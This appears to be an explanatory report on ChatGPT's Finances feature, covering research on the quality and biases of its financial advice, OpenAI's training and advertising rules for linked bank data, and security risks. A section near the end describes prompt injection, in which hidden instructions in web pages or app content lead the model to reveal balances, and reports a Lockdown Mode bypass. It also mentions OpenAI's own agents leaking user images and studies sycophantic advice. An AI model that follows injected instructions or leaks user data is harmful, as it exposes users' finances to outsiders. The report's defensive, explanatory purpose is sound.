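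*When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (PBS News, 2026) cites a 2025 Pearl.com survey in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com runs a platform for professional services and may benefit if people distrust chatbots. The figure also needs a comparison, since people lose money on tips from friends and on their own decisions.

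Older findings about chatbots' arithmetic are the most out of date. In 2025, researchers gave 12 finance questions to ChatGPT-4o and three other chatbots, and Al-Sibai's *Top Chatbots Are Giving Horrible Financial Advice* called the models "strikingly bad" at financial advice. Newer models calculate much better. In AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance*, which uses 238 hard financial reasoning questions, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 63%, a version that reasons before answering scored 76%, and a recent one scored 88%.

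Alibaba's cheaper recent model scored 87% at about a tenth of the cost of its best model. If OpenAI's models follow the same pattern, free users may not lose much accuracy on calculations by getting GPT-6 Luna instead of GPT-6 Sol.

ChatGPT can get the arithmetic right and still give poor financial advice. In *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*, Schlosky and Raskie reexamined its advice after an upgrade from version 3.5 to 4.0. The math had improved but the financial risks had not, according to Gies Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026), an article from Raskie's business school. Both versions are now obsolete, but OpenAI's savings plan has the same weakness, because its arithmetic is correct but its estimates are poor.

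### Saving and investing over a lifetime

The most thorough study of ChatGPT's general advice is the lifetime simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues. GPT-5.2 advised 1,000 simulated people every year from age 22 to 89 while their jobs, pay and investment returns changed at random.

The researchers compared the results with what their survey respondents were actually doing:

| | Survey respondents | Simulated people who followed the advice |
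|---|---|---|
| Own any stocks or stock funds | About two-thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Average share of savings in stocks | About 30% | About 65% |
| Less than $10,000 in savings | More than 20% in every age group | Almost nobody from age 30 |

GPT-5.2 mostly recommended broad funds and limited individual stocks, crypto and similar bets to a few percent of people's savings. It also brought up emergency savings or access to cash in 84% of answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned the subject. This is standard advice, and most of the respondents would probably be better off following it.

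The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. After a job loss, the simulated people's income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion even when they had plenty of savings. Someone who normally spends $4,000 a month, has $20,000 in the bank and now gets $2,000 a month in unemployment benefits could keep up their normal spending for ten months. A sensible plan might be to cut back somewhat and use part of this emergency fund. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports that researchers considered the suggested cuts too harsh.

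GPT-5.2 also tended to leave existing investments alone. If a person has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and the stocks rise by half, stocks grow from 60% to 69% of the portfolio and the person is taking more risk than they chose. The usual remedy is to rebalance by selling some stocks and buying bonds. GPT-5.2 usually advised people only on where to put new savings. Its portfolios drifted with the market about twice as much as those of real households in an earlier study.

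Many of its recommendations looked like rules of thumb. Nearly a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings a year, in line with a rule that many human advisers use. A retiree with $500,000 would almost always be advised to withdraw no more than $20,000 a year, even if they didn't want to leave money to anyone.

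To measure this caution, the researchers worked out what preferences would justify the advice. In their model, the discount factor is the weight a person gives to spending next year relative to spending now. It is normally slightly below 1 because people would rather have things sooner, but GPT-5.2's advice implied a factor of 1.034. At that rate, spending ten years from now gets about 40% more weight than spending today.

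A kinder explanation, the researchers suggest, is that people often save less than they plan to, so a target that is too high may lead them to save roughly the right amount. But someone who follows every recommendation would spend decades living more frugally than necessary.

GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model released months later, gave similar advice to GPT-5.2 overall, and its advice implied a discount factor of 1.032. The study's setup could make ChatGPT's advice look worse than it is in Finances. The researchers set GPT-5.2 to a low level of reasoning, capped its answers at 200 words and gave it no memory of earlier advice, whereas Finances had a reasoning model as its default at launch and can save a user's goals.

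### Whether more data makes the advice more personal

Linking accounts gives ChatGPT more information, but the study suggests that figures alone do not fix long-term advice. In one check, Choukhmane and colleagues added every detail their model tracked, such as age, income and savings, to the questions ordinary people had written. The advice hardly changed. It still included deep spending cuts after a job loss and still let portfolios drift.

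The structured prompt that did improve the advice contained similar figures, but the researchers credit most of the improvement to the prompt's lifetime-planning framing and its other content, such as assumptions about taxes, Social Security and investment returns. GPT-5.2 still did not rebalance more actively with this prompt.

This weakens one of the main arguments for Finances, at least for retirement and investment planning. Budgeting is different, because ChatGPT cannot identify where someone overspends without seeing their spending, and Finances provides individual transactions, while the study provided only a few totals. But a user with a long-term question may gain more from asking ChatGPT to plan for the next 30 years, including when to draw on their savings, than from linking another account.

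*One Size Fits None*, published in April 2026, tested leading models' investment advice and found that the models do not make good use of the personal details they already have. Their advice depended mainly on how much risk clients said they could tolerate. Age, income, investment horizon (how long until the client needs the money) and the need for ready cash made little difference. The paper calls this problem "heuristic collapse".

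A 30-year-old saving for retirement and a 63-year-old who will need the money in two years should usually get very different portfolios, even if both say they are comfortable with moderate risk, because the older client has little time to recover from a crash. A model that relies on stated risk tolerance may give them nearly the same portfolio. The paper argues that checking individual answers cannot reveal this problem, because each answer could look reasonable by itself.

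Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's recommended share of stocks fell after about age 45, which suggests that age affects its advice. But the share fell less than their economic model prescribed, so both their study and *One Size Fits None* suggest that the advice adjusts too little. In *One Size Fits None*, web search improved diversification for every model and led the models to use more of the client's details for several types of investment, but it did not solve the problem.

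Advice also varies between models. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor: Same Client, Different Advice* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 hypothetical investors. Human planners disagree too, so such differences do not prove that any model is wrong, but at least some clients must be getting a portfolio that suits them less well.

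According to Michigan Public, finance experts think AI advice works best for people with very basic questions and for experienced users who are ready to share a lot of information. The Finances feature could help people in between by supplying some of that information. These users would still have to mention what their accounts don't show, such as a planned career break or an employer's retirement match they have never claimed.

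### Agreeing with the user

Researchers also worry that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. This could be expensive in personal finance, where someone may want approval to buy a car they cannot afford.

The evidence so far is mixed. One respondent in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings, and reported trouble justifying any spending. The researchers changed the figures to fit a simulated 26-year-old earning $68,810. GPT-5.2's advice was sympathetic but not reckless. It gave the person "permission" to spend more and suggested a separate account for fun, with $300 to $600 a month. It also recommended an emergency fund and automatic investing, and the whole plan put about 29% of after-tax income into savings.

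GPT-5.2 also adjusted its advice sensibly to people's worries. When questions mentioned inflation or a possible recession, it recommended saving about four percentage points more of income. When they mentioned financial hardship, it recommended saving about ten points less, since people struggling to pay bills need the money now.

Advice on investment risk is more troubling. If a model bases a portfolio mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance, it relies on a judgment that many people make badly. Someone who has never lived through a market crash may sincerely say they can handle one. A good adviser would ask when the client needs the money and what they would do if they lost a third of it. People's answers to such questions can also change each time they are asked, and *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses repeated answers about risk tolerance to test how consistent AI advice is.

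A friendly manner may make weak advice harder to question. Caddy (2026), in *I asked AI for financial advice on everyday money decisions*, found ChatGPT "a surprisingly helpful money coach" and saw that as a problem. Linked accounts could help because ChatGPT can compare what users say with what they do. If someone claims to be careful with money but has a growing card balance, ChatGPT has the data to point it out. Independent testers could test this with invented accounts whose transactions contradict the user's claims.

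### Differences by sex, race and income

ChatGPT's advice can depend on who is asking. In the lifetime study, Choukhmane and colleagues found that average wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher when all the questions were written by men than when all were written by women. Men's questions led GPT-5.2 to recommend investing more in stocks, which earn more on average but carry more risk.

To find out why, the researchers took questions that did not reveal the writer's sex and randomly added a label such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in recommended stock funds remained when men's and women's questions carried the same label, so that part came from what people wrote. The other third came from the label, as GPT-5.2 recommended more stocks for a man than for a woman who asked the same question.

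The larger part of the gap is easier to defend, since people who express more worry about losses may want a safer portfolio. The part that comes from the sex label is much harder to justify. Users of Finances may not avoid that part by leaving out their sex, because ChatGPT may know their sex from earlier conversations, and Berke and colleagues showed that purchase histories reveal it fairly reliably.

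The same experiment found no such effect for race, but a University of Georgia study found differences by both race and gender. The study, published in the Journal of Financial Planning in June, tested seven AI tools on emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and portfolio allocation, Quartz reported. The two studies used different models and questions, so both results could be right. The Georgia researchers noted that the varying advice "wasn't necessarily incorrect", according to University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* Even if two people both get acceptable advice, one could end up with less money because of a detail that should not have mattered.

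The advice may vary too little with income. *One Size Fits None* found that income barely affected the investment recommendations, although people with low incomes and no savings are much less able to afford a loss. The lifetime study is weaker evidence for people with low incomes because its survey included too few of the lowest earners.

People who had never used AI for financial guidance wrote questions that led GPT-5.2 to recommend lower saving rates than it did for people who had, and their simulated wealth at 60 was about 5% lower. Now that Finances is free, more of its users are likely to be new to asking AI about money. OpenAI could narrow the gap by having ChatGPT ask a few standard questions about goals, job security and retirement benefits before it gives a plan.

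## What OpenAI may do with the data

OpenAI may train its models on conversations about a user's linked accounts unless the user turns this off in settings. On the Free and Go plans, it may also place ads below these conversations, including ads from lenders and brokers. Its published terms do not make clear whether it can train on the account data itself or use that data to choose ads.

### Training, storage and deletion

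Users have to piece the rules together from several documents. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, an index of the company's legal documents, lists extra privacy notices for ChatGPT Wallet and for Health, the part of ChatGPT that connects to medical records, but none for Finances. The main sources are the Finances help page and OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers all of ChatGPT. The policy is dated September 10, three weeks before free users got the feature.

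| Data | Can it train models? | How long OpenAI keeps it | What disconnecting does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data from Plaid | Unclear | While the account is connected | Deletes it within 30 days |
| Credit report from Experian | Unclear | While Experian is connected | Deletes it within 30 days |
| Conversations | Yes, if the training setting is on | Until the user deletes them | Nothing |
| Financial memories | Probably, if the training setting is on | Until the user deletes them | Nothing |

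According to OpenAI, Plaid also deletes the data tied to the ChatGPT connection within 30 days, though it may keep some where the law allows or requires it. A user who has linked the same bank to another app through Plaid has to end that connection separately.

When a user deletes a conversation or a memory, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days. The privacy policy makes exceptions for security, fraud prevention, legal obligations, and content that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account for training. If someone links a bank account, discusses their debts with the training setting on, and later opts out and deletes the chats, OpenAI may keep any copies it has already prepared for training.

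Under the same policy, OpenAI may share aggregated or de-identified data with third parties, and the policy does not exempt bank data. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify anyone, but de Montjoye and colleagues found that card records can identify people even without names. The policy allows OpenAI to share both average grocery spending across thousands of users and de-identified individual histories, though the averages would be much safer to share.

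OpenAI says it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, but it does not say whether bank transactions count as sensitive. If they do, this statement would answer much of the critics' worry about profiling.

### The training setting

The training setting, labeled "Improve the model for everyone", is under Settings > Data controls. The privacy policy describes turning it off as opting out, so it is on by default. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the same rule for the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

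Everyone who can link a bank account, including Pro subscribers, is on a plan where OpenAI trains on user data by default. The plans where it does not, Business, Enterprise and Edu, do not include Finances. Users can opt out of training, and the Finances help page does not mention any feature that stops working when they do.

### Account data quoted in a chat

Suppose a user asks how much they spend on medicine. ChatGPT looks up 60 transactions and replies that the user has spent $410 at two pharmacies since June. The reply is part of the conversation, so the training setting almost certainly covers it. It is harder to tell whether the setting also covers the 60 transactions that ChatGPT read but did not show, or the thousands of others OpenAI has synced.

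OpenAI's broadest wording would cover all of them, because the privacy policy counts "data from connected services" as content, and OpenAI may train on content unless the user opts out. That phrase dates from February, before Finances existed, according to Wigington Intelligence's blog post *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*. The connected apps page also allows training on information that ChatGPT accesses from apps, which would include the 60 transactions.

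OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* is more restrictive. It applies the setting to "eligible conversation content" and says restrictions on some connected sources can exclude "connected information or particular tool responses". A tool response is what an app sends back when ChatGPT requests data, such as the 60 transactions. OpenAI does not name the restricted sources, so users cannot tell whether Finances is one of them.

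It is unclear whether Finances counts as an app for these purposes. Users disconnect it under Settings > Apps, but OpenAI calls it "first-party" and distinguishes it from the plugins that can place trades.

OpenAI has written a clearer rule for medical records. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, rules out training its foundation models on synced health data or using that data to target ads. OpenAI may still use conversations that refer to the data, and "content derived from it", to improve its models if the user's settings allow. If the same rule applied to Finances, OpenAI could train on the $410 reply but not on the transactions behind it. OpenAI may already handle financial data this way, but it has not promised to.

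In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* said that the company did not train its foundation models on Health conversations, a promise it has since narrowed. Finances users never had that protection, because OpenAI's launch announcement in May tied their conversations to the general training setting.

If a user turns the setting off before asking anything about money, then under either reading OpenAI should not use the conversation or the account data for training.

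### How ads work on the Free and Go plans

Until October, no plan had both Finances and ads. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, US ad tests began on February 9 and ads are limited to the Free and Go plans, while only Pro and later Plus subscribers could link their accounts to Finances.

Labeled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. The ad system compares the conversation with each ad's text, its landing page and the topics the advertiser has chosen. If several ads fit, it ranks them by factors including relevance and the advertisers' bids. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), the system uses a language model to work out what someone wants from several messages. Someone who asks about a used car, then about monthly payments, could therefore see an ad for a car loan without asking about one.

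If ad personalization is on, OpenAI can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Its list of possible signals includes "personalized model responses" in the current chat. A reply that mentions a user's $6,000 card balance at 24% interest seems to fit that description. The ad system could then get information about the debt from the reply, even if it has no access to the linked account.

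It is less clear whether the ad system uses financial memories. OpenAI calls them a dedicated type of memory for financial conversations, which suggests that it does not, but its ad rules refer to "memory" without excluding any type.

In August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ads were chosen based on the current conversation, not past chats or memories. That probably describes Europe, where OpenAI does not yet offer personalized ads, so it may not apply to US users, the only people who can use Finances.

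OpenAI does not include linked account data in its list of ad signals. It has ruled out using synced health data for ads, but has not ruled out using linked account data.

OpenAI could also use bank data to check whether ads work. Its privacy policy allows it to measure the effectiveness of ads shown to Free and Go users, and to receive information from advertisers about what those users buy. A linked credit card account would show many of the same purchases. OpenAI does not say that it uses linked accounts for this, but its terms do not clearly prohibit it.

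Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and OpenAI says it never gives them chats, memories, names or email addresses. But if a lender, for example, chooses to advertise in conversations about card debt, it can guess that anyone who follows the ad to its website was discussing card debt.

OpenAI also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, because the two run on separate systems. This separation means that ChatGPT normally does not have access to the ad below its answer. It might recommend paying off a card without new borrowing while the ad offers a loan that costs more than the card. The user can get ChatGPT's opinion of the ad by selecting "Ask ChatGPT" in the ad's menu, but only if they think to do so.

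### Whether money is a sensitive topic

OpenAI does not treat money in general as a sensitive topic. On its help page about ads, it rules out ads near sensitive topics and gives personal health, mental health and politics as examples.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, also bar ads from conversations that reveal "serious financial hardship" or unstable housing, and from discussions about gambling. Ads can appear in other conversations about money. OpenAI blocked ads in financial advice conversations by default until April, about a month before Finances launched.

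The policy does not define "serious". Someone asking which savings account pays the most interest can probably expect ads, while someone two months behind on rent and afraid of eviction should not see any. But many users will be somewhere in between, such as a person who owes $9,000 on credit cards, makes the minimum payments and asks for a plan. OpenAI's help page suggests almost the same question to new Finances users. Companies selling personal loans would want this person as a customer, and the wrong loan could hurt them badly.

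OpenAI judges hardship from the conversation, so it can miss hardship that appears only in the user's account. A user may ask cheerfully about a vacation while their checking account shows three overdrafts that month. To recognize the hardship, the ad system would need information from the account, which privacy critics want to keep from it.

The simplest solution would be to show no ads in any conversation that uses linked accounts. OpenAI's earlier help page *What is ChatGPT Health* said that the company showed no ads in Health and did not use health information for ads. The same rule for Finances would cost OpenAI some revenue, but the company would not have to decide how much debt counts as serious.

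### Which financial companies can advertise

Lenders and brokers can advertise to US users if OpenAI approves them. OpenAI decides case by case and may ask for proof of a license.

| Allowed with approval | Not allowed |
|---|---|
| Deposit accounts, credit cards and payment services | Credit repair |
| Personal loans, car loans and leases, and mortgages | Debt settlement and other debt assistance |
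| Brokerages and other investing services | Alternative investments, such as bullion |
| Insurance, financial planning and credit monitoring | |

The bans keep out some businesses that look for customers in financial trouble. But a personal loan ad can reach many of the same people, and the policy sets no limit on the loan's interest rate.

Budgeting apps may also advertise if they do not promote financial products. But in September, OpenAI clarified that it can decline ads that conflict with its "competitive position", so it could refuse an ad from an app that competes with Finances.

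In October, 404 Media found that advertisers could also upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs for OpenAI to match to ChatGPT users, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). A credit card company could presumably use this to reach its existing customers, or to leave them out of a campaign for new ones. OpenAI told 404 Media that targeting a list requires at least 25,000 matched users, that advertisers cannot see who matched, and that OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours.

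OpenAI has a growing financial interest in these rules. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on August 31 that ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so that is less than $1 per user a year. A lender that expects to earn several hundred dollars from a loan can afford to bid far more than $1 for a customer. Conversations about money could therefore become some of the most valuable places to advertise, which would make banning ads there more expensive for OpenAI.

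### Policy changes and sharing with marketing partners

OpenAI changed its advertising and privacy rules repeatedly in 2026. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the ad rules between March and mid-August, and OpenAI's own changelog now lists seven. These are the changes that affect financial data most:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
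| February 9 | Ad tests begin for US users on Free and Go |
| March | OpenAI publishes its first ad policies |
| April | Financial advice conversations become eligible for ads |
| April 30 | Privacy policy adds purchase data from advertisers and sharing with "marketing partners" |
| July | Ad policies clarify which financial companies may advertise |
| October 2 | Finances begins reaching Free and Go users |
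| November 20 | Ad policies give more detail on sensitive conversations |

The April 30 change drew the most criticism. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* quotes new wording under which OpenAI shares "limited information with select marketing partners" to promote its own products on other companies' sites. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* calls this a departure from OpenAI's earlier promise never to sell users' data to advertisers, but acknowledges that the new policy does not authorize sales.

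"Departure" is too strong a word if the sharing is as limited as OpenAI says. On a separate help page, OpenAI says it gives social networks and large advertising platforms a cookie ID, an IP address, or a scrambled version of the user's email address or phone number. It may add basic facts, such as whether someone has signed up for the free plan or visited a page about an OpenAI product. It says it does not share conversations or uploaded files. A person who reads about Finances on OpenAI's website might see an ad for it on a social network, but the network would not receive their bank balance.

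Some of this sharing happens without the user choosing it. WIRED found that the marketing settings were on by default for free users, according to Askhoma's repost of the story, *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*.

When Finances launched in May, Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI faced a class action accusing it of sharing ChatGPT data with Google and Meta. The lawsuit predates the wide release of Finances, so it is not evidence that OpenAI has shared anyone's bank records. But the alleged sharing is the kind that OpenAI's promises are supposed to prevent, and users cannot check what the company sends to its partners.

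### What users can change

Most of the relevant controls are in ChatGPT's settings, but each covers only part of the data:

| Goal | What to do | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training on future chats | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls | Copies that OpenAI has already prepared for training |
| Keep past chats and memories out of ad selection | Turn off "Past chats and memory" under Ads controls | Ads related to the current chat |
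| Turn off personalized ads | Turn off "Personalize ads" under Ads controls | Ads related to the current chat |
| Remove ads for free | Choose lower message limits on the Free plan | The training setting |
| Remove ads by paying | Upgrade to Plus or Pro | The training setting |
| Stop sharing with marketing partners | Opt out under Data controls > Marketing Privacy | Ads inside ChatGPT |

Free and Go users who turn off personalized ads apparently also stop the ad system from using replies that quote their account balances. OpenAI lists ChatGPT's personalized replies as an ad signal only when ad personalization is on. When it is off, the ad system can still use the topic of the current chat.

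The free option without ads also removes some tools, such as image generation, and is not available on Go. Someone who mainly wants to ask about their spending a few times a week may find that a reasonable trade. Temporary chats have no ads either, but they cannot use linked accounts.

Users can also limit what they share in the conversation. OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* tells people not to enter card numbers, security codes or PINs, none of which Finances needs.

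Someone who wants to stop using Finances and remove as much data as possible should work in this order:

1. Disconnect the bank accounts and, separately, Experian, so that ChatGPT cannot retrieve the information again.
2. Delete the financial memories from the menu on the Finances page.
3. Delete every conversation that mentions the accounts, including archived ones.
4. On Free or Go, delete the ads data under Ads controls, which OpenAI may keep for up to 30 more days.

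## How the data could reach outsiders

Outsiders could get data from Finances through a stolen ChatGPT login, a breach at OpenAI, Plaid or another supplier, an attack on the AI model, or a court order. No leak or theft of this data had become public by early December 2026. An intruder could read and copy what the feature shows, but its read-only access would prevent them from moving money through it.

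The clean record is encouraging but short, since Finances is less than seven months old and has been free for only two. Data exposures can also take a long time to be discovered. OECD's *ChatGPT Launches Financial Management Feature, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats the feature as a plausible future hazard.

### What a thief could do without moving money

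Bank records help a criminal sound like the victim's bank. Suppose a thief knows that a user received $2,310 from their employer on Friday and spent $84 at a pharmacy on Tuesday. A caller who claims to be from the bank's fraud team and mentions both payments is far more convincing than one who knows only a name. The caller might then persuade the user to move their savings to a "safe" account. If the user sends the money themselves, US rules on unauthorized transfers generally do not require the bank to refund it.

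A thief can use account balances to decide which victims are worth the effort. An employer's name makes a fake payroll email more believable, and a list of subscriptions does the same for a fake renewal notice. Credit reports can help a thief pass identity checks, because some companies ask customers about past loans and addresses.

Even without access to the user's money, a thief who finds payments to a casino or a divorce lawyer can blackmail the user by threatening to tell their spouse.

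### A stolen ChatGPT login

Someone who signs in as the user can open the dashboard, read past conversations and financial memories, and have ChatGPT summarize it all. That makes the account a high-value target, as Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told The Record.

A user may have strong protection on a bank account but only a reused password on the ChatGPT account that displays its data. Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would stop most thieves who had only the password.

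It is less useful if an attacker takes over a session after the user has signed in. Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session*, reported such a flaw in September. In October, The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) described another that could expose private conversations. OpenAI has fixed that one. Users cannot repair such flaws, but they can log out of other sessions and delete unneeded chats and memories, as Diana Kelley of Noma Security advised, which would leave an intruder less to find.

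The read-only limit applies only to Finances, so a thief who controlled a Plus or Pro account might be able to use ChatGPT on websites where the user was still signed in. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before completing a payment, but the thief could confirm it. ChatGPT Wallet's fingerprint or face scan is a better safeguard.

### Breaches at OpenAI and its suppliers

In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' information to others without any attack. OpenAI said some users could see the titles of another person's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period on March 20. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiration dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed very few people's details had reached someone else.

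The cause was a fault in how OpenAI's servers fetched user data from temporary storage over shared connections. If a server canceled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next person whose request used it. OpenAI fixed the fault and added a check that the data belongs to the user who asked for it.

A similar bug today could show someone a stranger's balances. That person could not spend the money. Multi-factor login would not prevent the exposure, because both users would have signed in correctly.

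In the next incident, in November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a supplier that analyzed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

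The stolen data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI at first described those affected as users of its developer service. On December 19 it added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help center or logged in to the developer site, and said it had already notified them. Criminals cannot get into a bank or ChatGPT account with this data alone, but they can use it to write convincing emails that trick people into giving up their logins. OpenAI warned users to watch for such emails.

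On May 13, 2026, two days before Finances launched, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* disclosed that malicious code in a widely used software library had infected two employees' devices. The attackers took some login credentials from OpenAI's internal code, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached user data. The company had already begun introducing settings that would have blocked the download, but the two devices did not have them yet.

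Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, reported that OpenAI's own AI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users in September 2026. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) added that the images came from users who had allowed training on their data, and had passed through a filter meant to disconnect them from their owners. OpenAI said the links to the images were not publicly accessible and that most of the images were now offline.

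The Brussels Times called this the first known security incident at OpenAI to affect user data, but the 2023 bug had already done so. No bank data is known to have been involved. But the same training setting applies to conversations in Finances, so turning it off also reduces the chance of this kind of leak.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported in November that some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The known incidents exposed fairly little information, and none involved linked accounts. Still, two of them were OpenAI's own mistakes, which is a poor sign for a company that now holds bank records.

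### A breach at Plaid

Plaid had a data exposure shortly before Finances launched. Phone companies often reassign disconnected numbers to new customers, and in rare cases Plaid matched a number's new owner with the previous owner's Plaid account. In its letter to those affected, Plaid (2026) said that the new owner, or an app they had connected, might have seen the previous owner's information, which could include a name, date of birth, address, driver's license or Social Security number, and bank account number. The exposure did not include bank usernames or passwords.

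The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 294 affected people nationwide. The problem dates back to December 25, 2024, and Plaid notified those people about 16 months later, on April 27, 2026. The notice gives April 22 as the date of discovery, but Plaid told regulators in a letter that it finished its review around then, so it must have found the problem earlier.

The number of people affected is tiny for a company that connects thousands of apps, and Plaid removed the incorrect connections. The type of data is more worrying, because the incident shows that Plaid can hold full account numbers, which ChatGPT cannot see, and identity details, which are much more useful for opening accounts in someone else's name. Cyber Daily's *US fintech firm OpenAI is using for linking bank accounts to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a law firm was looking for people to join a possible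 class action.

The same mistake could in principle put a stranger's accounts on someone's Finances dashboard. Anyone who gives up a phone number should therefore review their connections in Plaid Portal, the company's website for managing them.

Because ChatGPT's access is read-only, a thief who stole the permission Plaid holds for it could view the customer's account data but not move money. That limit does not apply to permissions the same customer has given to a payment app through Plaid. Where Plaid still logs in with the customer's bank password, theft of the password would be more serious than theft of either permission.

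### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, a document or an email from a connected app, to get the system to follow them. A language model receives both this material and the user's request as text, and can treat the outsider's instructions as the user's.

Finances increases the amount of data such an attack could expose. ChatGPT can use linked account data in ordinary conversations, some of which may also involve web pages or other apps. If an attack succeeded, ChatGPT could reveal a user's balances or debts to the outsider. Read-only access would prevent a payment through Finances but not this disclosure.

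OpenAI's published defenses include training its models to ignore hidden instructions, monitoring for attacks and asking users to confirm some actions. It also has Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts how ChatGPT exchanges data with outside systems. This is a sensible approach because it can keep data from leaving even when an attack has manipulated the model. But in November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a flaw, since patched, that let chat data out despite the restrictions.

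Users can reduce the risk by keeping questions about money out of conversations in which ChatGPT reads unfamiliar material. Temporary chats are better for that material because ChatGPT cannot use linked accounts there. Disconnecting apps they no longer need also helps.

### Court orders and subpoenas

A court can require OpenAI to keep or hand over data, even when the company's access to bank accounts is read-only. A subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, can also go directly to the user.

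A court can usually get someone's statements from their bank, so linking an account adds little to what it can learn about their transactions. But the user's conversations with ChatGPT can reveal things the statements don't. In a divorce, for example, a bank statement might show a $5,000 withdrawal, while a chat might show that the user had asked how to keep it from their spouse.

The main precedent is the copyright case that The New York Times and other news organizations brought against OpenAI. On May 13, 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output even if users had deleted it. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order was "sweeping, unprecedented" and ignored users' privacy choices. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI kept the data in a separate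 system that only a small legal and security team could access.

The two sides then agreed to end the duty to save new data. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, ended it as of September 26, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK was exempt, and that OpenAI would continue to save output from certain accounts the parties had agreed on.

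OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not hand over the stored data "at this time". The following month, the court ordered it to give the news organizations a separate sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. These conversations predated Finances. The lawsuit was still active in autumn 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

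The case shows that a court can override OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days. A similar order today would probably cover a reply that includes a user's card balance. It might not cover the synced transactions used to produce the reply, because those are not ChatGPT's output.

### Which protections help

Defenders of Finances can point to several safeguards, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

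| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers | Payment fraud after a stolen login or a breach at OpenAI | Scams and blackmail, or theft of account numbers from Plaid |
| Multi-factor login | Access with a stolen password | Hijacked sessions, company breaches and court orders |
| Temporary chats | Prompt injection that targets linked accounts | Theft of data already in the user's account |
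| Plaid's security certifications | Common security failures at Plaid | Unusual errors at Plaid, or any breach at OpenAI |
| Disconnecting accounts and deleting chats | Later theft of the deleted data | Use of copies that a thief has taken or a court has ordered OpenAI to keep |

OpenAI lists three security standards that Plaid meets: ISO 27001, ISO 27701 and SOC 2. For these standards, outside auditors check how a company manages security and privacy. Their checks are better evidence than the company's own assurance, but auditors cannot test every situation and could easily miss a recycled phone number. At the launch, Dylan Lerner, an analyst at Javelin Strategy, called Plaid "a safe shortcut" for AI companies that need financial data, according to American Banker. That description is fair if the alternative is giving a chatbot a bank password.

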